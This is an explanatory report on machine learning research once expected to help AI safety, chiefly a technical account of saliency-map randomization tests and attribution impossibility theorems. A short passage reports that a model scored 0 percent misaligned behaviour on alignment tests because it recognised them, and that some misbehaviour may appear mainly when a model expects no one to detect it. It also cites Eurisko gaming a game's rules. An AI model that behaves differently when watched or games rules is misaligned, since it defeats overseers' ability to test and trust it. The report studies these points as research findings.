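# Machine learning research that was expected to help AI safety and mostly did not

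## What was hoped for and how a failure is judged

Machine learning is the part of computer science in which programs get their behavior from data instead of from rules a programmer wrote. AI safety is the effort to keep such programs from doing serious harm, and much of it concerns future systems more capable than today's. Safety-directed research is research people do to make AI systems safer. Undirected research is machine learning research people do for any other reason, such as better performance, a product, or curiosity.

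Undirected research sometimes matters a good deal for safety. Four lines of it looked likely to help but mostly did not. Feature attribution methods score each part of an input by how much it mattered to a model's output; for a picture, the scores form a saliency map, an image of the important pixels. Generalization bounds are theorems that give an upper limit on how much worse a model does on new data from the same source than on its training data. The infinite-width theory of neural networks describes training in an idealized limit, using a fixed measure of similarity between inputs called the neural tangent kernel. The fourth line is a family of algorithms for handling distribution shift, a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it meets in use. The outcomes of these four lines bear on a dispute about how people who care about safety should choose their research.

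### The argument from unplanned payoffs

Newcomers to safety research soon have to explain how their work could have an impact. MATS's *Research Plan* (2024), an assignment for trainees in an AI safety research program, is marked out of 100. The "theory of change", an account of how the project could reduce a particular risk, is worth 40 points, and the description of the risk is worth another 20. The organizers modeled the assignment on a grant application, so it also gave trainees practice in writing for funders.

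Richard Ngo, who researches alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend), explains in *Defining alignment research* why it may be hard to tell an honest story about the impact a project will have. Great research often joins ideas from several subfields, and the connections appear only as the work goes on. Physicists who studied the motions of the stars, for example, ended up with laws for every object on Earth. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of neural networks, explained in *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* why it chooses projects by their likely effect on safety. In a comment on the post, Ngo asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to forecast how mechanics or evolution would change the world, and then trying to do so before they had the theory. In *What just happened?* (2026), Ngo adds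 that impact stories are also too easy to produce, because the future could go so many ways that a researcher under pressure can usually find a future in which the project matters.

The argument is that requiring all researchers to explain in advance how their work will help safety may do more harm than good, because the rule would have screened out some undirected research that helped in ways nobody planned.

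Machine learning research can help AI safety even when that is not its aim, and *Unintentional AI safety research* gives several examples. Douglas Lenat built a program called Eurisko to study how machines might discover rules of thumb. He used it to win the US championship of a role-playing game in 1981 and 1982 by exploiting a loophole it had found in the rules, which safety researchers now call specification gaming. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples, inputs with small alterations that make a network give a wrong answer. Other researchers made pictures of what single units inside a network respond to, and those pictures became a proof of concept for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer networks.

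But a list of successes doesn't show how many lines of research failed. A line of research counts as a hit if safety work came to rely on it for a named task by a stated date, and the hit rate is the share of lines in a defined set that became hits. Ten hits among twenty lines would be a strong argument for leaving researchers alone, and ten among twenty thousand would be a weak one, but the list of ten would look the same. The pool here is large. *Unintentional AI safety research* puts the output of AI researchers from 2010 to 2020 at hundreds of thousands of papers in English alone.

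The essayist and investor Paul Graham (2017) points out that Newton also spent a great deal of time on alchemy and theology, which in Newton's day looked about as promising as physics. In Graham's words, "Newton made three bets. One of them worked." People who cite Newton in favor of curiosity are citing only his physics.

Targeted research also produces lucky discoveries. Yaqub (2016), in *Serendipity*, built a database of 118 of them, starting from the archive of the sociologist Robert Merton. Merton had collected such stories for decades and admitted that many were exaggerated or apocryphal. Two of the four types Yaqub distinguishes come from targeted searches. Charles Goodyear, for example, had been looking for a heat-resistant rubber for ten years when he found one by accident, after a mixture of rubber and sulphur touched a hot stove. Yaqub concludes that serendipity does not necessarily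 strengthen the case for basic research or weaken the case for targeted research.

In *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, the DeepMind team concedes that the most important insights may come from undirected exploration and agrees that some of the field should pursue it. But they think researchers do more of this work than its value justifies because they enjoy it so much. They would let people explore freely for a fixed period, then test whether the insights help with a concrete task. Their own target is a good signal within two weeks. The two sides therefore disagree about how much of the field's work should be exploratory, which can't be settled by looking only at the successes.

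Misses also help us judge the practice of asking researchers to explain how their work will improve safety. Someone expected each miss to help, often for reasons that sounded good. If work backed by such reasons often fails, the practice filters out less bad research than its supporters suppose.

### Training a model, in miniature

Suppose we predict taxi fares from distance with a very simple model, fare = *w* × distance. The number *w* is the model's only parameter, a quantity that training adjusts. One receipt shows a 2-mile ride that cost 6 dollars. If *w* starts at 1, the model's output is 2, which is 4 too low. The loss measures how bad the output is. A common choice is the squared error, here 16. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as the parameter changes. For this model it equals 2 × distance × (output − fare), or 2 × 2 × (−4) = −16. The minus sign means that raising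 *w* lowers the loss, so the training program raises *w* by a fraction of the gradient's size, say 0.1 × 16 = 1.6, to 2.6. Now the output is 5.2 and the loss is 0.64. After many receipts, *w* settles near the real price per mile. Large language models are trained by the same procedure, with billions of parameters or more.

The receipts used to set *w* are the training data. To test the model, we hold back other receipts, the test data, and measure the loss on those. The training loss and test loss can differ a lot. A model with as many parameters as there are receipts may reproduce every fare in the training data, including one the driver miscounted and one with an enormous tip, and then do badly on the next ride. This is called overfitting, and a generalization bound gives an upper limit on it.

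Such a bound assumes that both sets of receipts come from the same source. That assumption fails if the model was trained on daytime rides and the company uses it at night, a problem called distribution shift. A model can also pick up a spurious signal, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has no real connection to the task. If passengers happened to pay for all the long rides by card, a model that is given the payment method could end up basing its prices on it.

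A neural network replaces the single multiplication with layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The width of a network is the number of units in a layer. For the taxi problem, a network with one layer of *m* units between distance and fare has 3*m* + 1 parameters: a weight in, an offset and a weight out for each unit, plus a final offset. It has 31 parameters at width 10 and 3,001 at width 1,000. Infinite-width theorists study training as *m* grows without limit, because the mathematics becomes much simpler there. In networks of ordinary size, the units also change during training to respond to whatever suits the task, which researchers call feature learning.

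### Three jobs for safety work

People hoped these four lines of research would help AI safety in three ways.

One hope was that feature attribution would reveal hidden flaws in a trained model, such as reliance on a spurious signal or a goal that nobody intended, before they did damage. For example, if the saliency map for a chest X-ray highlights the hospital's printed label rather than the lungs, the developers know they have a problem.

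Another hope was to predict how a model will behave in new conditions, such as unfamiliar inputs or further training that makes it more capable. Infinite-width theory offered equations that researchers could solve instead of training the network. *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* (2023), a paper about two puzzles in how networks learn, suggests that a science of deep learning could help predict when and how a network acquires a capability or behavior. It also warns that such a science might speed up dangerous capabilities. Researchers working on distribution shift designed algorithms to make a model's behavior in new conditions match its behavior in the old ones, so that test results would still apply and there would be less to predict.

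The most demanding job is guaranteeing a limit on bad behavior. Generalization bounds have the right form for this because they give a limit that, with high probability, the model's error rate will not exceed. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) says that classic statistical learning theory, the field these bounds come from, may help people understand and control AI systems, but that large models may not fit current theory.

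Hendrycks, Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt (2021) divided the field differently, into four problems: withstanding hazards, identifying them, steering systems, and reducing hazards in deployment. Sorting by job is useful because different jobs have different standards for success. For example, a guarantee that holds one time in five is worthless, but a tool that finds one in five hidden flaws is worth having because people can fix the flaws it finds.

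### When a line of research counts as a miss

A line of research counts as a miss only if people expected it to help with a named task and it had not done so by a stated date.

Somebody must have written the expectation down. Otherwise a critic could call any theorem a failure for not doing what its author never proposed.

The task has to be named, because otherwise people argue about the same work with different tasks in mind. In the discussion under his post, Ngo credits Chris Olah, a founder of mechanistic interpretability, with having done more for alignment than almost anyone else, while another commenter calls Olah's work approximately irrelevant to it. Adversarial examples also get opposite verdicts. They are among the successes listed above, but the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, presented the field that grew up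 around them to alignment researchers as a cautionary tale. Both verdicts can be right, because showing that small changes fool networks is a different task from building networks that small changes cannot fool.

A field's own metric can't serve as the task for judging whether its research helped safety. For example, the DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting a network's internal activity into readable parts. Researchers improved the standard error score for these tools, but the team writes in *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* that it was unclear what the better scores meant.

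Judging failure requires a date, because without one, any line of research can be described as about to succeed. This report uses the end of 2026, which gives the youngest of the four lines seven or eight years. That is a fair trial for an algorithm but perhaps a short one for a theory, and a line that has failed by then could still succeed by 2030. Some theorists have not given up. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (April 2026) still lists safety among its three kinds of reason for wanting such a theory, partly because theory might support mechanistic interpretability.

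Medical research has been judged this way before. In 2003, Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues followed up on 101 articles from leading basic science journals of 1979 to 1983, each of which had clearly promised a major clinical application. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* reports that they looked for definite outcomes, such as a randomized trial or a licensed treatment, and found only one technology in wide use.

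"Failure" covers three different situations. Sometimes the claim is false, as when a method that supposedly reveals what a model relies on does not. Sometimes the claim is true but unusable, like a theorem that a model's error rate is at most 100 percent. Theorists call such a bound vacuous. And sometimes a result is useful elsewhere, say to engineers who want to train networks faster, but does not solve the safety problem. A funder would want to treat these differently. Earlier testing catches false claims. For true but unusable ones, it would help to ask at the start how strong a result must be before anyone could act on it. Work that is useful elsewhere may have been worth funding, though not as safety research.

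Many of the original hopes had little to do with advanced AI. The people who developed attribution methods spoke mostly of trust and debugging, such as helping a doctor decide whether to believe a diagnosis or an engineer find an error. Work on distribution shift was about robustness, such as keeping a classifier accurate in a new hospital. Some safety researchers extended these hopes to systems that might deceive or overpower people, but others did not. For example, *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, a set of openly subjective ratings, gives out-of-distribution robustness 1 out of 10 for helpfulness in preventing an existential catastrophe. An attribution method that fails at debugging has therefore missed its developers' target, but exposing a deceptive AI is a goal that safety researchers added.

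Researchers first tested most of these ideas on image classifiers, networks that give a picture a label such as "dog". Today's concern is language models acting as agents, which run code, use other software and carry out long tasks. A classifier makes one decision per picture, with a known right answer, while an agent makes many decisions in a row, and the worst can matter more than the average. Ngo notes that the misbehavior alignment researchers most want to prevent may be very rare and arise mainly when a model expects nobody to detect it.

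Even testing on held-out data works less well for agents. *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* recounts that when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behavior had dropped to 0 percent because the model had become much better at recognizing tests. When researchers partly suppressed the internal signal of that recognition, the rate rose to roughly 8 percent. A classifier of dog photographs doesn't have this problem. There is therefore little reason to expect a method that failed on pictures, where people could check every answer, to work on agents.

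## Saliency maps and the randomization tests

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used saliency maps to show what an image classifier had learned and to locate objects in photographs, and they did not mention safety. Their method had an error rate of 46.4 percent in an object-locating contest, without being trained on the objects' positions. The winning method, which was trained on them, had an error rate of 29.9 percent.

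Others soon expected more. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) described a use for explanations at each stage of AI's progress. While AI is weaker than people, explanations should help researchers find its failures. Once it is about as good, they should help users decide how far to trust it, and once it is much better, they should help people learn from it. The team also used Grad-CAM maps to find bias in a dataset. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) reported that people hoped explanations would satisfy regulators, help engineers debug their models and perhaps reveal bias or other unintended effects of training.

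DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded some of this work through a program on explainable AI. The program's web page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, says that soldiers will need explanations to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" their machine partners. Saliency was only one of the program's approaches. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *Deep Learning and Security*, list eleven teams, whose methods included written justifications and well-chosen training examples. One team, at Raytheon BBN, used the method from *Grad-CAM* in a system that answered questions about images. *Understanding AI with Saliency Maps* (2022), by Kitware, the company that led work on the program's toolkit, suggests that a map may show that a model has had too little training, that someone has poisoned its data, or that it relies on a spurious signal.

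### How the maps are made

A model could score a two-pixel image for "dog" as *f*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the brightness of each pixel. If *x*₁ = 0.9 and *x*₂ = 0.1, and the weights after training are *w*₁ = 2 and *w*₂ = −3, the score is 1.8 − 0.3 = 1.5.

In a gradient map, unlike in the taxi example, the gradient is the rate at which the score changes as a pixel changes, while the parameters stay fixed. For the two-pixel model, it is (*w*₁, *w*₂), or (2, −3). Simonyan and colleagues ignore the signs and draw the sizes, so the second pixel is brighter on the map. A small change to that pixel would alter the score more than the same change to the first.

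A deep network is not linear, but very close to a particular image it behaves almost as if it were. If *S* is the score for a class, the map at image *x* is

|∂*S*/∂*x*|,

and in a color picture each pixel gets the largest of its three color values. A computer finds the gradient by backpropagation, which works from the score back to the pixels one layer at a time. A single backward pass is enough, so the maps are cheap. In deep networks they also tend to look like static, and several later methods are attempts to clean them up.

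SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image *N* times, makes a map *E* for each noisy copy, and averages them:

(1/*N*) Σ *E*(*x* + *g*ᵢ),

where each *g*ᵢ is a fresh draw of noise. On the two-pixel model this changes nothing, because the gradient is (2, −3) for every image.

Other methods multiply the gradient by the input. Here that gives (1.8, −0.3), which adds up to the score, and the first pixel now matters more. Integrated Gradients refines this by averaging the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one before multiplying. For this model, it gives the same answer if the blank image is black.

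Guided Backpropagation changes how gradients pass backward through a ReLU, the function that turns negative sums into zero. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the gradient if the ReLU's output was zero, because a small change in its input then has no effect on the score. Guided Backpropagation also blocks every negative gradient. With a ReLU between each of the two pixels and the score, the ordinary gradient is still (2, −3), but Guided Backpropagation gives (2, 0), which drops the evidence against "dog". Jost Tobias Springenberg and colleagues introduced the method in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014). They liked its sharper pictures and noted that it does not compute a true gradient.

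GradCAM, the method from the *Grad-CAM* paper, is for convolutional networks, which slide small filters across a picture. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that records how strongly the filter responded at each place. Call the grids in the last convolutional layer *A*ₖ. GradCAM gives each grid a weight by averaging the gradient over its *Z* cells:

αₖ = (1/*Z*) Σᵢⱼ ∂*S*/∂*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*).

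It then adds up the grids using these weights and replaces negative totals with zero:

*L* = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ*A*ₖ).

For example, if two grids have weights 0.5 and −0.2, a cell where their values are 4 and 5 gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 5 = 1. The map is coarse, only 14 by 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used. To get finer detail, they enlarged it and multiplied it, pixel by pixel, by the Guided Backpropagation map, and called the result Guided GradCAM.

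### Breaking the network to test the map

Saliency maps are hard to check because nobody has a correct map to compare them with, so people often judged them by how sensible they looked. Adebayo and colleagues introduced a test that doesn't need a correct map. They randomized the network's learned weights and checked whether the map changed. If a map stays the same, an engineer can't use it to debug the network, because a network that had learned nothing would produce the same map.

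The model parameter test replaces trained weights with random numbers. The cascading version starts with the layer nearest the output and works down, randomizing one more layer at each step until all the weights are random. The other version randomizes each layer in turn and keeps the trained weights in all the others, which shows which layers the map depends on.

In the data test, the researchers shuffle the labels, so that a handwritten 3 may be labeled "7", and train a new network until it predicts the shuffled labels for more than 95 percent of the training examples. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues had already shown that large networks can memorize random labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new pictures. The researchers then compare its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the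 same maps as one trained on the real diagnoses, the maps could not be explaining how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

The largest network in the study, Inception v3, sorts photographs from the ImageNet collection into categories. The team randomized it in 17 stages. They also used smaller networks for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. Before randomization, the two MNIST networks were 99.2 and 98.7 percent accurate. The data test used only the smaller networks.

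The team used four scores to measure how much a map had changed. Two were rank correlations, which compare how two maps rank the pixels, with 1 meaning the same order and 0 meaning no relation. One kept the plus and minus signs and the other dropped them. The third score, SSIM, compares the local brightness, contrast and structure of two pictures, and the fourth compares the directions of their edges. As a check, the team compared real maps with random noise and got values very close to zero on all four.

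Gradient maps and GradCAM passed because they changed when the network did. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed, since their maps stayed almost the same no matter how much of the network the researchers randomized. For a network trained to estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the bones, the Guided Backpropagation map looked virtually the same after the researchers replaced every weight with a random number.

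The results were less clear-cut than the list of methods that passed suggests. Measured by SSIM, GradCAM's maps for the ImageNet network changed about as little as those of the two methods that failed. In the data test, the Guided Backpropagation maps did change visibly, but the researchers were worried because the maps for the network trained on shuffled labels still highlighted most of the digit. Those maps would have looked plausible to anyone who saw only them.

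The failed maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a neural network. Adebayo and colleagues worked out why this can happen in a tiny network that slides one 3-by-3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. For a given filter, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine units around it are active. That pattern is the same throughout a patch of even color but changes at an edge, so the map shows edges even if the filter is random. A person who sees the outline of a bird on a map may conclude that the network recognized the bird, even though the outline may only reflect edges in the photograph.

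### When the picture stays and the signs flip

Whether Integrated Gradients and gradient times input passed the test depended on how the maps were compared. After several stages of randomization, people could still make out the bird in the map, and the rank correlation between the maps' absolute values stayed high. But when the values kept their signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

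The two-pixel model shows how both can happen. Replacing the trained weights 2 and −3 with random ones, say −1 and 0.5, changes gradient times input from (1.8, −0.3) to (−0.9, 0.05). Without signs, the first pixel still dominates, because it is nine times as bright as the second and the method multiplies by brightness. With signs, the order reverses, because the first pixel now counts against "dog" instead of for it. The plain gradient is not multiplied by brightness, so its map changes even without signs. Its sizes go from (2, 3) to (1, 0.5), which moves the brighter spot on the map from the second pixel to the first.

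The dispute began before the main paper. A 2018 workshop paper by Adebayo, Gilmer, Goodfellow and Kim, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, reported that random and trained networks gave similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, replied in a note that nearly 80 percent of a typical MNIST image is black, and that Integrated Gradients with a black starting image gives every black pixel a score of zero. Any two maps of the same image therefore agree on most pixels, whichever networks produced them. This pushed the correlation close to 1 when signs were ignored. When they counted only the other pixels, still ignoring signs, the correlation dropped to about 0.4, roughly what you get by multiplying one image by two different sets of random numbers. When they kept the signs and counted all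 the pixels, it dropped to 0.

Sundararajan and Taly were right that Integrated Gradients depends on the weights, and Adebayo and colleagues reported the correlation both with and without the signs of the scores in the main paper. But engineers look at the maps themselves, where the change after randomizing the weights was easy to miss. Using different colors for positive and negative scores helps, although the shape of the digit was still obvious. Sundararajan and Taly agreed that the maps needed more careful drawing. They also said they were not claiming that the methods were trustworthy, only that the workshop paper had not shown them to be untrustworthy.

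### Was the test fair to Guided Backpropagation?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blamed the choice of task. An MNIST image contains only a digit. A correct map for a trained network should therefore highlight the digit, but a random network may respond to it too. The maps for the two networks could then match even if the method is perfectly sensitive to the network. ImageNet photographs, which often have one object in the middle, may cause the same problem.

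They put this in the language of causal inference. The task is a confounder, something that influences both of the things being compared: it determines what the trained network learned and also which images the researchers draw maps for. To isolate the effect of the network on the map for an image *x*, they compare the trained network *M*ₜ with a random one *M*′ on every task *t* the image could belong to, and add up the differences:

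Σₜ [*S*(*x*; *M*ₜ) − *S*(*x*; *M*′)] × Pr(*t* | *x*),

where *S* now stands for the map and Pr(*t* | *x*) is the probability of the task given the image. Adebayo and colleagues had in effect included only ordinary tasks.

So Yona and Greenfeld made up tasks for which they knew what the map should show. In the first, they took half the MNIST digits, deleted the bottom half of each, and trained a network to tell whether a digit was whole. In the second, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit. Both of these networks were 99 percent accurate. In the third, they pasted together pairs of small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one photograph in each pair determined the label. The network trained on these pairs was about 77 percent accurate.

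Guided Backpropagation passed on these tasks. In the espresso example, the trained network's map highlighted only the coffee, while a random network's map highlighted both photographs. The plain gradient did equally well, so the researchers saw no reason to prefer Guided Backpropagation.

These experiments refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation ignores the network. They are weaker evidence that the method is useful, because they consist of example maps on tasks designed to make trained and random networks differ. The developer of the bone-age model has an ordinary X-ray and a map that would look the same if the network were random. That map may be correct, as Yona and Greenfeld's argument allows, but it gives the developer no reason to think the network learned anything.

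Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected to the scoring. SSIM includes the factor

(2σ_AB + *C*₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + *C*₂),

where σ_AB measures how far two maps vary together, σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much each varies on its own, and *C*₂ is a constant. If a method produces pure noise, σ_AB is about zero and so is SSIM, which the test counts as an excellent result. Gradient maps are noisy, so some of their advantage may come from the noise.

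They also showed that randomizing a network from the top leaves much of it in place, and a faithful map should not change much if the network hasn't. The lower layers still pick out the same parts of the picture, and strong signals tend to stay strong when they pass through random weights. By their formula, if one group of units is ten times as active as another of the same size, the weaker group has about a 3 percent chance of contributing more. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer. When the team randomized one layer of such a network, its scores for the thousand ImageNet categories remained clearly correlated with the old ones.

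This is a good reason to distrust the early steps of the cascade, but it does not explain the bone-age result, because the researchers randomized every layer in that test.

In a different kind of test, Binder and colleagues blurred the parts of the image that each map ranked highest and measured how far the network's score fell. Guided Backpropagation did substantially better than the plain gradient, as did several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that some of the team had helped invent. A map that barely depends on the network's weights can do well on this test, probably because most image classifiers need the outlines of the main object, so a method that finds outlines will often be right. But such a method would find outlines whether or not the network used them, so it would help least with an unusual network, such as one that relies on a hospital's label in the corner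 of an X-ray.

### Repairing the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix these problems with two new versions of the parameter test. The first averages the maps over 50 noisy copies of each image, as SmoothGrad does, before comparing them, so that a method's score benefits less from noise in its maps. This made the gradient methods look worse and hardly affected Guided Backpropagation. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one ImageNet network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

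The second version does not compare maps directly. It measures how complex a map is before and after the researchers randomize the whole network. They sort the pixel scores into bins and calculate the entropy, ξ = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the share of pixels in bin *i*. Entropy is low when most pixels fall into a few bins and high when they spread evenly over many. The result of the test is the relative increase,

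(ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained.

If a map's pixels fall equally into two bins before randomization and equally into four afterward, the entropy doubles and the result is 1. The idea is that a random network has nothing orderly to explain, so a faithful map of it should be more disordered than the original.

By this measure, Guided Backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 finding. No method was consistently best. Every method's maps changed to some degree when the network was randomized, so all of them passed as a yes-or-no test, but Hedström and colleagues judged that all did poorly in absolute terms. Their new measure also has problems, since in some settings it ranked maps made of random numbers, which should always come last, above GradCAM or SmoothGrad. They also rated the reliability of each version of the test from 0 to 1, and the averages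 ranged from about 0.52 to 0.74.

If a small change to the test can reverse the ranking, we should not use the test to rank methods. Binder and colleagues recommend using it only to check whether randomization affects the maps at all. Even then, it is unclear how much change is enough. Adebayo and colleagues saw no change in Guided Backpropagation's maps where Hedström and colleagues found some.

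### What a pass is worth

A failure is evidence about the network and task tested. If the map is the same for a trained and a random network, nobody should use it to find out what training did to that network, and the claim that it reveals what the model relies on is false in that case. Guided Backpropagation failed this way on several ordinary image classifiers, though Yona and Greenfeld showed that it does not fail everywhere.

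Passing is much weaker evidence than failing. A program could use the network's weights to seed a random number generator and then fill the map with random numbers. It would easily pass the parameter test, because changing one weight would change the whole map, but the map would be useless.

GradCAM passes the randomization tests but can still mislead. People were already using it in medical imaging when *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) pointed out that it can highlight places the network did not use, because it averages the gradient over each feature map. Suppose a feature map has two cells, both holding 4, with gradients of 3 and −1. Multiplying cell by cell gives 12 and −4, so the first cell supports the class and the second counts against it. GradCAM instead averages the gradients to get 1 and gives both cells a 4.

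The randomization tests also don't measure whether the maps help the people who read them. According to Gunning and Aha, DARPA's program planned to measure whether explanations helped users predict a system's behavior, do their tasks and know when to rely on the system. A map can depend on every weight in the network without helping users do any of these things.

The tests nevertheless became a standard part of the field. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, lists them among the ways to evaluate a method, and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends them to networks that find and label several objects in one picture. Some researchers read too much into a pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents a new kind of image classifier with built-in saliency maps and reports that the maps changed a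 lot under randomization. The paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees", but the random map seeded by the network's weights would have changed just as much.

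## Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and the impossibility theorems

A map that passes the randomization tests can still be wrong, and it is hard to check directly. If an engineer deletes the pixels that a map ranks highest and the network's score falls, the score may have fallen because those pixels mattered or because the network had never seen a picture with holes in it. Comparing the map with a person's outline of the object is also inconclusive, because the background may also matter, such as the leaf under a butterfly. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, reported that they could think of no experiment that separated the faults of a map from those of the network or of the altered pictures. They therefore wrote down properties that any good method should have, which they called axioms, and looked for a method that had them.

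### Completeness and linearity

Researchers wanted attribution methods to give credit to any feature that changes the output, but the plain gradient can fail to do this. Take *f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*), which rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is 0, so the only feature gets no credit, even though the output would be 0 without it. To define "without it", many methods use a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of every feature, such as a black image.

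A method is complete if the attributions φ add up to the difference between the output for the input *x* and the output for the baseline *x*′:

Σⱼ φⱼ = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′).

If there are several baseline inputs, *f*(*x*′) is replaced by the average of *f* over them. A method is linear if its attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of its attributions for each model. For example, if a taxi fare is a charge for distance plus a night surcharge, the credit for distance should not depend on the surcharge.

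Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input, has both properties. Its formula is

φⱼ = (*x*ⱼ − *x*′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*/∂*x*ⱼ (*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) dα.

The other well-known complete and linear method comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide the gains of a joint project among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied it to features and called the result SHAP. The features join one at a time, and each gets the average change in output when it joins, over all possible orders:

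φⱼ = Σ_S [|*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*S*)].

*d* is the number of features, and the sum runs over every group *S* that leaves out feature *j*. In the usual version, *v*(*S*) is the model's average output when the features in *S* keep their real values and the rest take values from the baseline data. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *j*.

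The two methods can disagree when features interact. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = min(*x*₁, *x*₂), which could be the number of pairs you can make from *x*₁ left shoes and *x*₂ right shoes. Suppose you have one left shoe and three right shoes, and the baseline is no shoes. Left shoes are scarcer all along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 3), so the gradient there is (1, 0). Integrated Gradients therefore gives 1 × 1 = 1 to the left shoe and 3 × 0 = 0 to the right shoes. SHAP averages over the two orders in which the left shoe and the group of right shoes can be added. Whichever is added first contributes nothing and whichever is added second contributes one pair, so each gets ½.

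Both answers, (1, 0) and (½, ½), add up to one pair, and Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between them somewhat subjective. But the choice matters to someone who wants more pairs, and (1, 0) fits that case better because another left shoe would make a second pair and another right shoe would not.

The axioms did not settle which attribution method to use. Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values satisfy a short list of properties that includes completeness, which they call local accuracy. But Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, pointed out that the same model can have many Shapley values, because people handle missing features differently. Some retrain the model without them, for example, while others fill in typical values. There were also claims that Integrated Gradients was unique, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in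 *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that others had since found counterexamples. Their paper offers new sets of axioms that do single the method out.

### Why the attribution may be no better than a guess

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, journal version 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues asked what a person can learn from a complete and linear attribution. People often want to know what would happen if one feature changed a little. A loan applicant may ask whether a higher income would improve the chance of approval, and a radiologist may ask whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. Some users rely on attributions to answer such questions. The paper cites a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on a trial's result.

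They treat the question as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis might be that raising the feature raises the output, and the alternative that raising it lowers the output. The user looks at the attribution φ and rejects the null hypothesis with probability *h*(φ). Specificity is the chance of correctly keeping the null hypothesis, and sensitivity is the chance of correctly rejecting it, each for the model on which the user does worst. Someone who ignores the attribution and flips a coin scores 0.5 on both. Someone who always rejects scores 0 and 1. Guessing always gives a total of 1, and the theorem is that no complete and linear method can beat it, whatever rule *h* the user follows:

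specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

The theorem needs two assumptions. The first is that the baseline includes values outside the range in question, such as a black pixel when the question is about small changes to a bright one. The second is that the set of possible models includes functions that behave in any chosen way inside that range and follow straight lines outside it. ReLU networks of ordinary size usually meet the second condition.

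The single-feature functions *A*(*x*) = ReLU(*x* − 2) and *B*(*x*) = ReLU(*x*) − 2 × ReLU(*x* − 2) show why the theorem holds. Let the input be *x* = 3 and the baseline 0, and suppose the user asks about values between 2 and 4.

| *x* | 0 (baseline) | 2 | 3 (input) | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A*(*x*) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| *B*(*x*) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

With only one feature, completeness fixes the attribution at *f*(3) − *f*(0), which is 1 for both functions. But raising *x* from 3 to 4 doubles the output of *A* and reduces the output of *B* to zero. A user who sees only the attribution has to treat both functions alike. If the user rejects the null hypothesis with probability *h*(1), specificity is at most 1 − *h*(1) and sensitivity is at most *h*(1), so their sum is at most 1. Linearity extends the argument to models with more features, because adding a function of another feature leaves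 the first feature's attribution at 1.

Bilodeau and colleagues fix a function's behavior near the input and then change the function elsewhere to give the attribution any value they choose. A positive attribution therefore doesn't imply that raising the feature raises the output, and a zero attribution doesn't imply that the feature has no effect.

### Eight datasets and a direct alternative

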